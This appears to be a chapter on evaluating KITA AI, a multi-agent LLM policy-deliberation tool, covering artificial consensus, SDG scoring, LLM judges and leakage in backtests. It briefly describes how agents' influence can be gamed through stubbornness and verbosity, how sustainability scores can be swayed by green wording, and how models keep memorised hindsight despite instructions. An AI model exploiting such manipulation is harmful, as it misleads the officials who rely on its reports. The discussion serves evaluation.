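Agents in simulated debates often agree too readily. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), a small Llama model took part in 362 debates under a neutral moderator, with no instruction to seek consensus. After three rounds, the average similarity between the agents' final positions was 0.88. This figure may overstate the agreement because it compares the meaning of texts, and two opposed statements about the same plan can have a lot in common.

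A comparison with real conversations gives firmer evidence. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States discuss 107 controversial topics in groups of four and privately rate their opinions before and after on a six-point scale. The cleaned data cover 2,788 people. The researchers then gave LLM agents the participants' demographic details, starting opinions and reasons, and simulated discussions among them. In a held-out set of groups, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among people and 0.34 among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B.

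One participant began with complete distrust of the mainstream news and still called it very biased in the last round. The corresponding agent announced a "change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Chuang and colleagues found that the agents responded too strongly to their partners' opinions. Further training on the human conversations largely corrected this, and the spread of private opinions then fell by only 0.06.

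Agents can stop discussing relevant evidence as they move toward agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes experiments in which each agent received a starting position and only some of the relevant facts. In models from three families, the agents' positions became more similar while facts dropped out of the discussion. In a KITA AI debate, the agents might similarly agree on Q because they had stopped mentioning the best argument against it, that it ignores boats.

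The opposite error, showing a disagreement that nobody has, can arise by chance. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o identical prompts and a setting that should have minimised randomness. They still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 exam questions, or 21%, although they had no personas, interests or values that could explain it. If two KITA AI agents end a single debate on different sides, that alone is therefore weak evidence that their personas caused the disagreement.

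*Preserving Disagreement* reports that using a different LLM for each value perspective substantially reduced artificial consensus in debates about child welfare and urban housing. But this method can also create false conflict. If one company's model plays the taxi drivers and another's plays the fishing crew, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. To find out, the official would have to swap the models and see whether the positions stay with the personas.

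### A thousand early agreements

Anthis and colleagues measured how much the outcome of such discussions depends on the question and the agents' instructions. Their first experiment concerned rules for swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. Each simulated person told an agent what rules they wanted. The agents then discussed the rules in groups of five, and a separate Policy Writer agent drafted a policy after each round. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed by the earliest round at which the process could end.

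General wording made this easy. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group where they had no representative. In the fuel case, all six agents could probably sign a promise to "protect vulnerable households during the reform", but that would not help the official choose between P and Q.

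Because the agents had agreed at once on a set of rules, Anthis and colleagues gave agents of the same kind a task in which they could not all get what they wanted. Each group had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI in education, these were giving every student access to AI tools, restricting AI so that students learn independently, protecting students from harm, and teaching them how AI works. The same roster in KITA AI may produce very different amounts of disagreement depending on whether an official asks for "a fair reform" or asks how to divide a fixed sum.

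The researchers completed 5,947 budget discussions, randomly varying each agent's instructions. They measured an agent's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one its persona wanted. If the persona wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half of their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80 points.

Agents gained influence by writing longer messages, cooperating less, speaking later, and stating their persona's preferred shares in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them accurately. Of five models from different companies, Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and Mistral-Large the least. Instructing an agent to use careful logic rather than simple emotional appeals made no significant difference to its influence.

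A second run of 6,000 discussions, with five of Google's Gemini models, shows the size of these effects.

| Change to an agent | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | 0.44 |
| Stating the preferred shares in numbers | 2.45 |
| Exaggerating the preferred shares | 2.12 |
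| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

The final budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to the wishes of a persona in the group, and budgets from other groups on the same topic scored 68.8, so a persona gained 6.2 points from having an agent in the discussion. If the effect of length is the same across the tested range, an agent told to write 100 words per message gains 3.4 points over one told to write five, more than half the gain from being represented at all.

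The instructions also pushed the agents towards agreement by telling them to "try to arrive at a positive outcome even if there is initial disagreement", though the agents were also told to argue for changes early on. KITA AI's prompts could push towards agreement or disagreement, and an official would need to read them to know which.

In the researchers' study of 746 people, participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 with the single AI system. They were evenly split on whether they would prefer an AI representative to a discussion with other people.

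People changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly (15.4 points on average) than when they had a representative (13.9). Participants whose agents were less cooperative had a more favorable view of using an agent rather than speaking for themselves, and one participant complained that "my agent was steamrolled". 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that others could manipulate such a system. They had good reason to worry, because people who can instruct their own agents gain by making them stubborn and long-winded. KITA AI avoids this problem because affected groups don't control their agents, but whoever writes the plugin decides how stubborn each group will seem.

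### What to vary before trusting a split

Suppose that in a KITA AI debate, the fishing crew rejects Q and the taxi drivers prefer it. Before using this result, the official should check whether it stays the same after changes unrelated to fishing or taxis.

| What to vary | Sign that the split is an artefact |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just repeat the run | Agents change sides between identical runs |
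| The personas, by giving every agent the same neutral one | The agents split about as often as before |
| Message length and cooperativeness | The proposal of the wordier or more stubborn agent tends to survive |
| Speaking order | Whoever speaks last tends to prevail |
| The LLM behind each persona | A position moves with the model when two personas swap models |
| One or two other members of the roster | The crew or the drivers change sides although their own interests are the same |
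| The question, from general principles to a fixed budget | The conflict appears under only one wording |

To interpret the last two rows, the official has to read the transcript and judge what caused the change. A persona may have changed sides because a new member of the roster made a good argument, and a fixed budget may have exposed a real conflict that general principles had hidden.

Testing every combination of settings would take too long. Two message lengths, two levels of cooperativeness, two speaking orders and three models make 24 combinations, and five runs of each would require 120 debates. It would be faster to choose the settings at random for each run, as Anthis and colleagues did. With 40 runs, each message length and each speaking order would occur about 20 times, which is enough to reveal a large effect.

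The official can then count how often each agent takes each position across the 40 runs. If the fishing crew's agent rejects Q in 38 of them, its position does not depend much on the settings. If the taxi drivers' agent prefers Q in 23 runs and P in 17, it has no stable position, because 40 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten, and the report should drop the claim that taxi drivers prefer Q. The crew's objection is worth checking with real fishing crews, since agents can be consistently wrong, as they were about the South Korean reactors.

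The official should record each agent's position and main reason in every run, because the final result can stay the same even when agents change sides. ADEPT's lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, although three personas changed sides. If the crew's agent rejects Q 38 times but gives the missing boat allowance as its reason only 12 times, the official should look at what it said the other 26 times.

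## Scoring proposals against goals and values

When the debate ends, the Report Engine reads the transcript and assesses each proposal through a value lens, which is a value system or a set of indicators. According to the United Nations University paper, any number of these engines can run on the same transcript, and each produces its own report. An official could get one report assessing proposals P and Q against the SDGs, another from a utilitarian engine and a third based on a local ethical tradition. The makers have published engines for several philosophical traditions and widely accepted sets of indicators, though the paper names only the SDGs. Other developers can add engines for their own regions.

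Keeping the reports separate is sensible because a single overall score would require someone to decide how many points of welfare equal one point of duty, and no tradition provides a way to convert between them. Because the reports all use the same transcript, if two of them differ on P, differences between debates can't be the cause. But any gap in the debate affects every report.

Separate reports don't remove the need for weighing. The SDG report alone has to deal with 17 goals that often conflict.

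### Goals, targets and indicators

The 17 SDGs have 169 targets, which in turn have more than 230 indicators. Goal 1, for example, is to end poverty. One of its targets is to at least halve, by 2030, the share of people living in poverty by their own country's definition. An indicator for this target is the share of the population below the national poverty line, which a statistics office can estimate from a household survey.

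UN member states called the goals indivisible and did not rank them. But a coal-fired power station that brings electricity to homes (SDG 7) also warms the climate (SDG 13), makes the oceans more acidic (SDG 14) and pollutes the air people breathe (SDG 3). By early 2019, researchers had published 70 studies of such interactions, according to Khot (2025).

In 2016 Måns Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck proposed a seven-point scale for these interactions. They meant it to apply to individual policies as well as to goals and targets.

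| Score | Name | Effect on the other goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Cannot be separated from it | Ending discrimination against women, and women's full participation |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Directly helps it | Electricity, and pumps for irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Makes it easier | Electric light at home, and homework |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect | Schooling for all, and protecting the oceans |
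| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options | Climate policy, and the choice of energy sources |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes with it | Growth in consumption, and reducing waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Makes it impossible | Full protection of a nature reserve, and public access to it |

A score can change from place to place. In the Nordic countries, growing crops for fuel has given farmers and forest owners another market, though people often assume it takes land from food. Nilsson and his co-authors also wanted to know whether an effect is reversible, whether it runs in both directions, how strong it is and how certain. A single number leaves most of this out. Higher diesel prices for three months and the permanent loss of a boat might both get −1, but the crew can recover only from the higher prices.

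Conflicts also arise within a goal. Under SDG 14, one target calls for an end to subsidies that contribute to overfishing, and another calls for small-scale fishers to have access to fish and markets. A diesel allowance for boats could count against the first and in favour of the second. *A Network-Based Framework to Identify Synergies and Trade-offs among SDG Indicators* (2026) argues for studying interactions between indicators because of such conflicts and because governments usually design policies at that level. If a KITA AI report gives SDG 14 a single score, the official can't tell whether a 0 means no effect or two large effects that cancel out.

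### Counting poverty twice

Suppose the SDG engine scores the fuel proposals from −3 to +3 on four goals. The scores are invented, and only their range comes from the scale above.

| | SDG 1, poverty | SDG 8, growth and jobs | SDG 10, inequality | SDG 13, climate | Total, equal weights | Total, SDG 1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, cash instead of the subsidy | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 2 | 1 |
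| Q, a cap on subsidised litres | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

P wins if the goals have equal weights, but Q wins if SDG 1 (poverty) counts twice, even though the facts about fuel, taxis and boats are the same in both cases. If *w* is the weight of SDG 1 and the other weights stay at 1, P's total is 3 − *w* and Q's is *w*, so they tie at *w* = 1.5 and Q wins above that.

Using equal weights and adding up the scores are also choices. Adding assumes that the step from +2 to +3 is worth as much as the step from 0 to +1. If P's climate score were one point lower, the proposals would tie.

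Leaving out a goal gives it a weight of zero. The table omits SDG 12, on responsible consumption, although one of that goal's targets asks governments to phase out wasteful fossil-fuel subsidies in a way that protects the poor. If P scored +2 on SDG 12 and Q scored 0, P would lead under both weightings. Rankings based on real scores are just as sensitive to the choice of criteria. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4's ratings of 13 local climate policies on 11 criteria. Switching a town's vehicles to electricity came second when the ranking used only the two climate criteria, and ninth when it used only the nine quality-of-life criteria.

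The two rows of the fuel table are also not comparable, because their scores make sense only against different baselines. P's scores make sense only in comparison with today's unlimited subsidy. A cap on subsidised litres should not increase emissions compared with today, so Q's −1 on climate makes sense only in comparison with having no subsidy at all. Measured against today, Q's climate score would rise, but its poverty and growth scores would probably fall, because a cap gives nobody more cheap fuel than they already have. The totals conceal this problem, and readers can discover it only if the report states the baseline.

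A report should therefore show the score for each goal, the weights, the goals it left out and the baseline it compares each proposal with. For each score, it should also show who gains and who loses. P's −1 on poverty could mean a small loss for every poor household, or a gain for most and ruin for fishers without bank accounts.

Printing the weights may not be enough to let officials judge them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies. Its safety rubric gives testing requirements a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would produce other scores, but the experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. An official would probably get more from a sentence such as "Q leads if reducing poverty matters more than one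 and a half times as much as each of the other goals", because a minister can agree or disagree with that.

### Where a number comes from

Suppose the report gives three figures on poverty: 21% of households live below the poverty line, P would raise this share by 0.5 to 2 percentage points in its first year, and P scores −1 on SDG 1.

The 21% is a measured indicator of the recent past, and a reader can look up the survey, its sample and whether it reached the islands. The range is a modelled forecast based on assumptions about prices, wages and the date of the first payment, which a reader can change to see how the forecast changes. The −1 is a judgement, and if an LLM produced it, it may not be based on any survey or equation. An LLM can also write "poverty would rise by 1.4 points" without running a model, and the decimal would make the guess look calculated.

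According to the United Nations University web page, KITA AI "quantifies real-world SDG trade-offs" by comparing arguments and impacts with measurable SDG targets. Comparing an argument with a measurable target doesn't make the resulting score a measurement. The system paper also states that the tool will provide quantitative indicators, but doesn't explain how it produces them. Unless a report identifies the survey or model behind a figure, officials should treat the figure as an LLM's judgement.

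### Simulating the fuel ration

The optional Simulator could supply proper forecasts. It is meant to connect KITA AI to outside social models, including agent-based models. The agents in these models are usually simulated people or firms that follow simple written rules, and they don't have to use an LLM.

The fuel ration shows why such a model can be useful. If 600 households have no vehicle and each use 5 litres a month, while 400 have one and each use 80, the government now subsidises 600 × 5 + 400 × 80 = 35,000 litres a month. If Q capped each household at 40 litres, it would subsidise 600 × 5 + 400 × 40 = 19,000 litres, a saving of 46%.

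But a household without a vehicle could buy its full ration and resell the 35 litres it doesn't need. Together these households would have 21,000 litres to sell, and the vehicle owners want only 16,000. The government would again subsidise 35,000 litres and save nothing. The sellers would earn some money, so Q would indirectly pay cash to families without vehicles, which is roughly what P does directly.

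This arithmetic assumes that every seller finds a buyer. An agent-based model could give each simulated household a location, a budget, neighbours and a rule for when to sell, and then run month by month. Resale might flourish in the capital, where drivers and sellers live on the same street, and fail on an island with one pump and a strict attendant. The model would report results for each group, so the official could see whether the deckhands gained, which a national average would not show.

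The results still depend on the rules. A modeller who forgot about resale would get the 46% saving in every run, and the consistency would look like good evidence.

A model of a fuel market can't simulate a hospital, so the makers describe the Simulator as highly domain-specific. Their examples of possible plugins include disaster response and hospitals. A ministry that wants a fuel forecast would need a model of its own fuel market, local data, and people who understand both. The paper also allows for simulations made up of interacting LLMs, which are easier to set up for a new subject but could reintroduce the errors LLMs make when they represent social groups.

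### LLMs as judges

If the user leaves out the Simulator, an LLM-based engine has to assess the proposals mainly from the transcript and the model's training. Identifying which goals a text is about is the easier part of this task. In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.0 matched experts' assignments of documents to SDGs about 80% of the time.

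The direction of an effect is harder to judge. Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025), in *Polarity Detection of Sustainable Development Goals in News Text*, tested open models on 576 short texts. Human readers had labelled each text as progress towards a given SDG, regression from it, or neither. Without extra training, the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled 61% of the texts correctly. It labelled half of the 219 neutral texts as progress.

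The researchers then trained several models for the task. The best of these, QwQ-32B, confused progress with regression only 12 times, compared with 31 for the untrained Phi-4. Cadeddu and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because they regard such reversals as the most serious errors. But QwQ-32B recognised only 64 of the 137 texts that described regression and labelled most of the others neutral, while Phi-4 had recognised 101. This trade-off would be bad for an official, who is unlikely to investigate a harm that the report marks as 0.

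These models are small and much less capable than those KITA AI can now use, and the human readers did not always agree either. The two readers who agreed least gave the same label to 58% of the texts they both labelled. But most of the texts described things that had already happened or were under way, whereas a KITA AI engine has to score a policy that nobody has tried.

Instructions can also be wrong about direction. Larosa and colleagues asked Gemini to find trade-offs between goals, and their prompt gave the example that climate change will increase poverty. But SDG 13 calls for action against climate change. If climate change increases poverty, climate action helps to reduce it, so the example shows two goals that support each other. Carvão and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only how relevant a policy is to a goal. As they point out, their scores don't distinguish a provision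 that promotes something from one that restricts it.

Several results suggest that LLMs score too generously. In *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), four models each classified almost all of 500 robotics papers as aligned with at least one SDG. Bina and colleagues quote an answer in which GPT-4 gave a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for helping a town adapt to climate change, but also wrote that the ban did not address heat, storm water or ecosystems. Their scale ran from 1 to 10, so it had no negative scores for harm. Published research may add to the optimism because, as Larosa and colleagues observe, it mainly reports goals helping each other.

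Using several models doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs rate academic documents better when researchers average several scores and vary the prompt slightly. This works best when the errors are independent. If *n* scores have the same error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

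σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

Averaging five independent scores reduces the variance from σ² to 0.2σ², but only to 0.84σ² if the scores have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all five share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability, along with their accuracy, their resistance to irrelevant features such as length and order, and whether someone can audit how they reached a verdict.

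An official can test for some irrelevant influences by swapping the order of P and Q, or by rewriting both proposals in the same plain style. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) warns that people can manipulate what LLMs say about sustainability. A ministry might raise P's score just by calling the policy a "green transition dividend".

Other evidence favours LLM judges. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), an LLM's scores for answers to policy questions correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral students in public policy who used the same rubric. The scores differed by 0.42 points on average, less than the smallest step on the scale. This supports using an LLM to check whether an answer meets stated criteria. It is weaker evidence that an LLM can predict how a fuel policy will affect poverty, because the students marked answers and did not observe effects.

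Bina and colleagues came closer to KITA AI's task when they compared GPT-4 with students and staff who had studied the climate policies. With the same ranking method, both had the same top four policies in the same order. Their rankings of the rest differed more. On the nine quality-of-life criteria, GPT-4's ratings put programmes that rescue surplus food last among the 11 policies that both had rated, while the people's put them fifth. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 can provide a starting point for deliberation, which seems fair as long as people do deliberate afterwards.

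*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have to assess LLM judges in the context in which they use them, so a good result on exam answers would not validate an SDG engine. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that users of LLM judges document how they validated the scores and, where appropriate, break down the results. For KITA AI, this would mean publishing accuracy for each goal. In Cadeddu and colleagues' test, Phi-4 had an overall accuracy of 61%, but it was right about 26 of the 36 texts on gender equality and only 16 of the 36 on peace and justice.

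### A benefit that is also a harm

Two value lenses could score the same effect in opposite ways, even if an engine predicted every effect correctly. Suppose the boat owners in a fishing village buy diesel for everyone and lend the deckhands money in bad months, and expect work and loyalty in return. Under P, each household receives its own cash, and the deckhands no longer need the loans.

Under a utilitarian lens, which looks at people's well-being, this is probably a benefit, because the deckhands have a steadier income and can leave a bad employer. It might be a harm under a lens based on ubuntu, a southern African tradition often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons", because families that used to rely on one another now deal separately with a payment office. If the first engine gives P +2 and the second gives it −2, the average is 0, the same score as a proposal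 that changes nothing, even though P has an effect under both lenses.

KITA AI's separate reports avoid this mistake. They would be even clearer if each described the effect before scoring it. The official could then see that both engines predict the deckhands will become independent of the owners, and differ only in whether they rate this as good.

People within each tradition also disagree, and a single score hides this. Someone else might interpret ubuntu to mean that an owner who keeps deckhands in debt has already damaged the community, and that P would help to repair it. A utilitarian who cares about satisfying people's preferences would want to know whether the deckhands like the old arrangement. An LLM's score of −2 for ubuntu reflects one interpretation, and the report should state which one and what would follow from a rival interpretation.

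Users choose the lenses, and could do so after seeing which ones favour their preferred proposal. An official can guard against this by choosing the lenses before the debate and publishing every report. Even then, the number of favourable reports means little. If four engines measure welfare in slightly different ways and a fifth is based on ubuntu, P might get four favourable reports out of five, but those four would share the same assumption about what counts as harm.

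## Testing the tool on past decisions

KITA AI's makers have built two pipelines for testing the tool on policy debates with known outcomes. In backtesting, the tool tries to reproduce the outcome while a Contextualizer plugin limits web searches to dates before the debate ended. Perturbation reruns a past case with some of the original facts altered, to check whether the proposals change to match. The makers added it because an LLM may have learned the real outcome in training, which a limit on web searches can't prevent.

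The United Nations University paper reports trials of both pipelines but names none of the cases and gives no success rates. It also doesn't define what counts as successfully reproducing a past decision. If a parliament capped subsidised fuel at 60 litres per household and the tool proposed a cap of 40 litres with an exemption for boats, one tester might count that as a success and another as a failure.

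The date limit is also lenient. Suppose a cabinet replaced its fuel subsidy with cash payments on 30 June, after six months of argument. A search that stops at 29 June can return articles reporting that the finance minister has the votes, and the tool could get the answer right from those articles alone. Setting the limit at the start of the debate would make the test harder and closer to the situation of an official who consults the tool before deciding.

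### How the answer leaks into a backtest

Date limits on web searches often fail. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, searching for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

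Later information got past the date filter for ordinary reasons. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, passed the filter for a 2021 question about North Korea, although its editors had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article revealed the answer in a list of related stories. Another page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The problem was worse for older questions because editors had had more time to change the pages. On Google, about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is a problem for policy backtests because testers who want to know how a policy turned out have to choose older cases.

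Leaks can make a poor forecaster look good. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues' model scored 0.24 when given only pages without leaks, and 0.11 when given pages with strong leaks.

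Search services built for AI agents have the same problem. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four services returned for open questions in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches once the outcomes were known. Even with a date filter, the repeated searches on one service, Exa, practically revealed the outcome for 92% of 60 questions. For the two others with a usable filter, the figures were 60% and 43%. The researchers avoid this problem by saving the search results while a question is still open. KITA AI's makers could start doing the same for policies now under debate, though they would have to wait for the decisions.

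Filtering pages by their content helps but isn't enough to prevent leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of the results that passed its content filter still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one among 100 results would be 1 − 0.9863¹⁰⁰, or about 75%, although many leaked facts would not reveal the outcome.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes two subtler leaks. Search engines rank old pages using present-day knowledge, so a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. A search about an old fuel reform might favour pages about the group that later defeated it. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth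 would live to 100, but a forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A KITA AI backtest needs a debate that ended, so a model that recognises the test can rule out indefinite delay.

None of these precautions affects what the LLM learned in training. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models kept their advantage on events from before their training cutoff even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. Developers' stated cutoffs are also unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the only firm limit.

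A vague memory of the outcome is enough to distort a test. Suppose that an LLM with no knowledge of the outcome would give proposal P a 40% chance, and that the government did adopt P. The Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth leaves (1 − *w*)² of the original score, so moving halfway removes three quarters of it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derived this rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and tested it by training two copies of a model on the same documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The rule predicted the improvement in score fairly well, except on the hardest questions, where its prediction was too high.

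Zhang and Stadie also prove that a common check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, cannot separate leakage from skill. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and four of five leading models failed the check on questions whose answers they could not have memorised. A tester needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training ended earlier. KITA AI lets users choose the LLM, which makes that comparison fairly easy to run.

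Even with leakage, a simulation can fail to match history. The six models that simulated South Korea's reactor panel had learned its real conclusion, yet their agents reached the opposite one. So although a successful backtest could be due to memory, a failed one is informative even if the model has seen the answer.

### What a score has to beat

Suppose 80 of 100 past bills passed. A program that always answers "pass" is right 80% of the time without reading any of them. A tool that correctly identifies 72 of the 80 bills that passed and 10 of the 20 that failed has an accuracy of 82%, only two percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for bills that passed and bills that failed, gives a fairer comparison. The tool scores (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%, and the program scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%.

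Simulated legislatures need the same comparison. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had LLMs play 710 members in 47 votes from 2024. Each model received a member's personal details and party, along with anonymised speeches from the political groups, and then voted for or against, or abstained. The best model scored 0.793 on an F1 measure that weights each answer by how common it was. Always voting in favour would have scored 0.666, because 77% of the real votes were in favour.

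The model almost never predicted an abstention. It did best on centre-left and progressive groups and worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. Without a persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals.

Most of what the personas contributed came from party labels. In a smaller model, a member's name alone gave a score of 0.681, adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and adding every other detail raised it only to 0.728. A KITA AI persona for a motorcycle-taxi driver has no label that predicts a position nearly as well.

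*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024), an earlier simulation of the US House of Representatives, predicted votes with about 92% accuracy. Each agent had a profile of a real member, including 20 past votes, and considered the bill in light of its own judgement, its district's wishes and its party's line. Party leaders and other influential members voted first, and the rest saw those votes before deciding. The best of five earlier methods reached 87% when given little training data. The comparison left out a useful baseline, the simple rule that members vote with their party leader.

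Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were relying on memorised votes by replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell by only one point. When they swapped the names of members with opposing views, it fell by less than two points. The agents were therefore probably not reproducing votes they associated with a name, although an LLM might still recognise a famous bill from its text.

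Accuracy fell to 81% when the leaders no longer voted first and to 83% without past votes. It stayed at 91% when the researchers deleted everything about the members' districts, so the agents could predict votes well with almost no information about the people the members represented.

### PolicyCast

*PolicyCast*, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to KITA AI's subject. It combines 1,260 AI policies with 711 expert analyses and tests whether LLMs can predict if a policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each affected group will benefit or suffer. The predictions are supposed to use only evidence from before the decision.

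The test of predicting whether bills would pass used 99 bills, of which 38 became law. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, because few federal bills on AI pass. An LLM given a summary of each bill did worse than this rule, scoring 0.80. Adding earlier events raised the LLM's score to 0.89, but hindsight may have helped, since Le and colleagues found that many of the events in their records came from analyses published after the bill. A group of eight agents that discussed the bills for three rounds reached 0.96, but 64% of the bills came before the end of its models' training, so some of that success may come from memory.

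For the other two tasks, Le and colleagues compared three setups on 153 policies. The first asked one LLM about all 34 stakeholder roles in a single prompt. The second ran a separate agent for each role, and the third also let those agents read one another's answers and revise their own. The score for benefit or harm is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, and always giving the more common answer scores 0.39.

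| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is affected (F1)** | | | |
| One prompt for all roles | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Separate agents, one revision | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **Benefit or harm** | | | |
| One prompt for all roles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

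The single prompt did best in every comparison. Le and colleagues think it helps a model to see all the stakeholders at once, and reading the others' answers afterwards did not make up for not having done so. Longer exchanges didn't help either. In a test on 20 policies, 20 rounds of targeted messages lowered the benefit-or-harm score by 0.09, and a debate left it unchanged because the agents revised only 4% of their answers.

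Worked examples from earlier policies helped more than detailed descriptions of the actors. Sixteen examples improved the benefit-or-harm score in eight of nine set-ups, while a description of what each actor does, wants and fears cut DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Training a model on earlier policies helped even more. On the 12 broad stakeholder categories, a small model that Le and colleagues trained this way scored 0.62 for finding affected groups and 0.85 for benefit or harm, compared with 0.40 and 0.67 for a model ten times its size without this training.

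Another experiment tested whether the agents persuaded one another. Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that an agent had accepted, restarted that agent from the same point, and changed its input. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases with no proposal, 35.5% with the other agent's full argument, and 40.5% when the prompt only listed the action as an option. So if the taxi drivers' agent in a KITA AI debate adopts the idea of a diesel allowance for boats, a mention of the idea may have been enough. A tester could check this by removing the argument and keeping the proposal.

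The agents could also give a plausible account that involved the wrong institutions. The agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other on a US research computing programme, but according to the records, the two companies had made separate commitments to the government. In a simulation of chip export controls, none of 77 coalitions linked US and Chinese actors. When agents were instructed to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

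These results suggest a baseline for KITA AI: one LLM that receives the same sources and writes the whole report in a single reply. If the debate does no better, its extra time and cost are hard to justify. The results don't show that KITA AI's debates are useless, because the models are old, the separate agents gave very short answers, and predicting who benefits is a different task from finding good objections.

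### Changing the facts of a past case

A perturbation test needs some changes that should alter the result and some that should not. Suppose a country replaced its fuel subsidy with cash payments, and its payment register covered 90% of poor households. If a tester lowers the coverage to 20%, P should survive the debate less often. Changing the minister's name should make no difference.

The invented figures below show how often P survives in 20 runs of each version, for three imaginary tools.

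| Version of the case | Expected effect on P | Recites history | Erratic | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| Register covers 20% of poor households | Survives less often | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Cash starts a year after the subsidy ends | Survives less often | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| Different names for the country and minister | None | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| P and Q in the opposite order | None | 20 | 8 | 15 |

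The tool that repeats the historical outcome gets a perfect score in an ordinary backtest, and the tester can detect the problem only by making decisive changes. Detecting the erratic tool also takes irrelevant changes and repeated runs. With one run per version, its result would change about half the time whatever the tester altered, so a tester who made only decisive changes could mistake this for adaptation.

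Changing a fact by degrees is more informative. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes such a test on a well-known job-training dataset. LLMs may remember the dataset's published effect of $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by various amounts. The agent's estimates rose by about 80 cents for each dollar added to the true effect and were almost never close to $1,794. A KITA AI tester could set the register's coverage at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and see whether P survives more often at each step.

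The tester should write down the expected effect of each change before running the test, because an unchanged answer is sometimes correct. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that FinMem, an LLM agent for stock trading, kept over 82% of its predictions when researchers altered past news, prices and financial indicators. This probably reflects memorised patterns, but some of the changes may have given the agent no good reason to revise its forecast.

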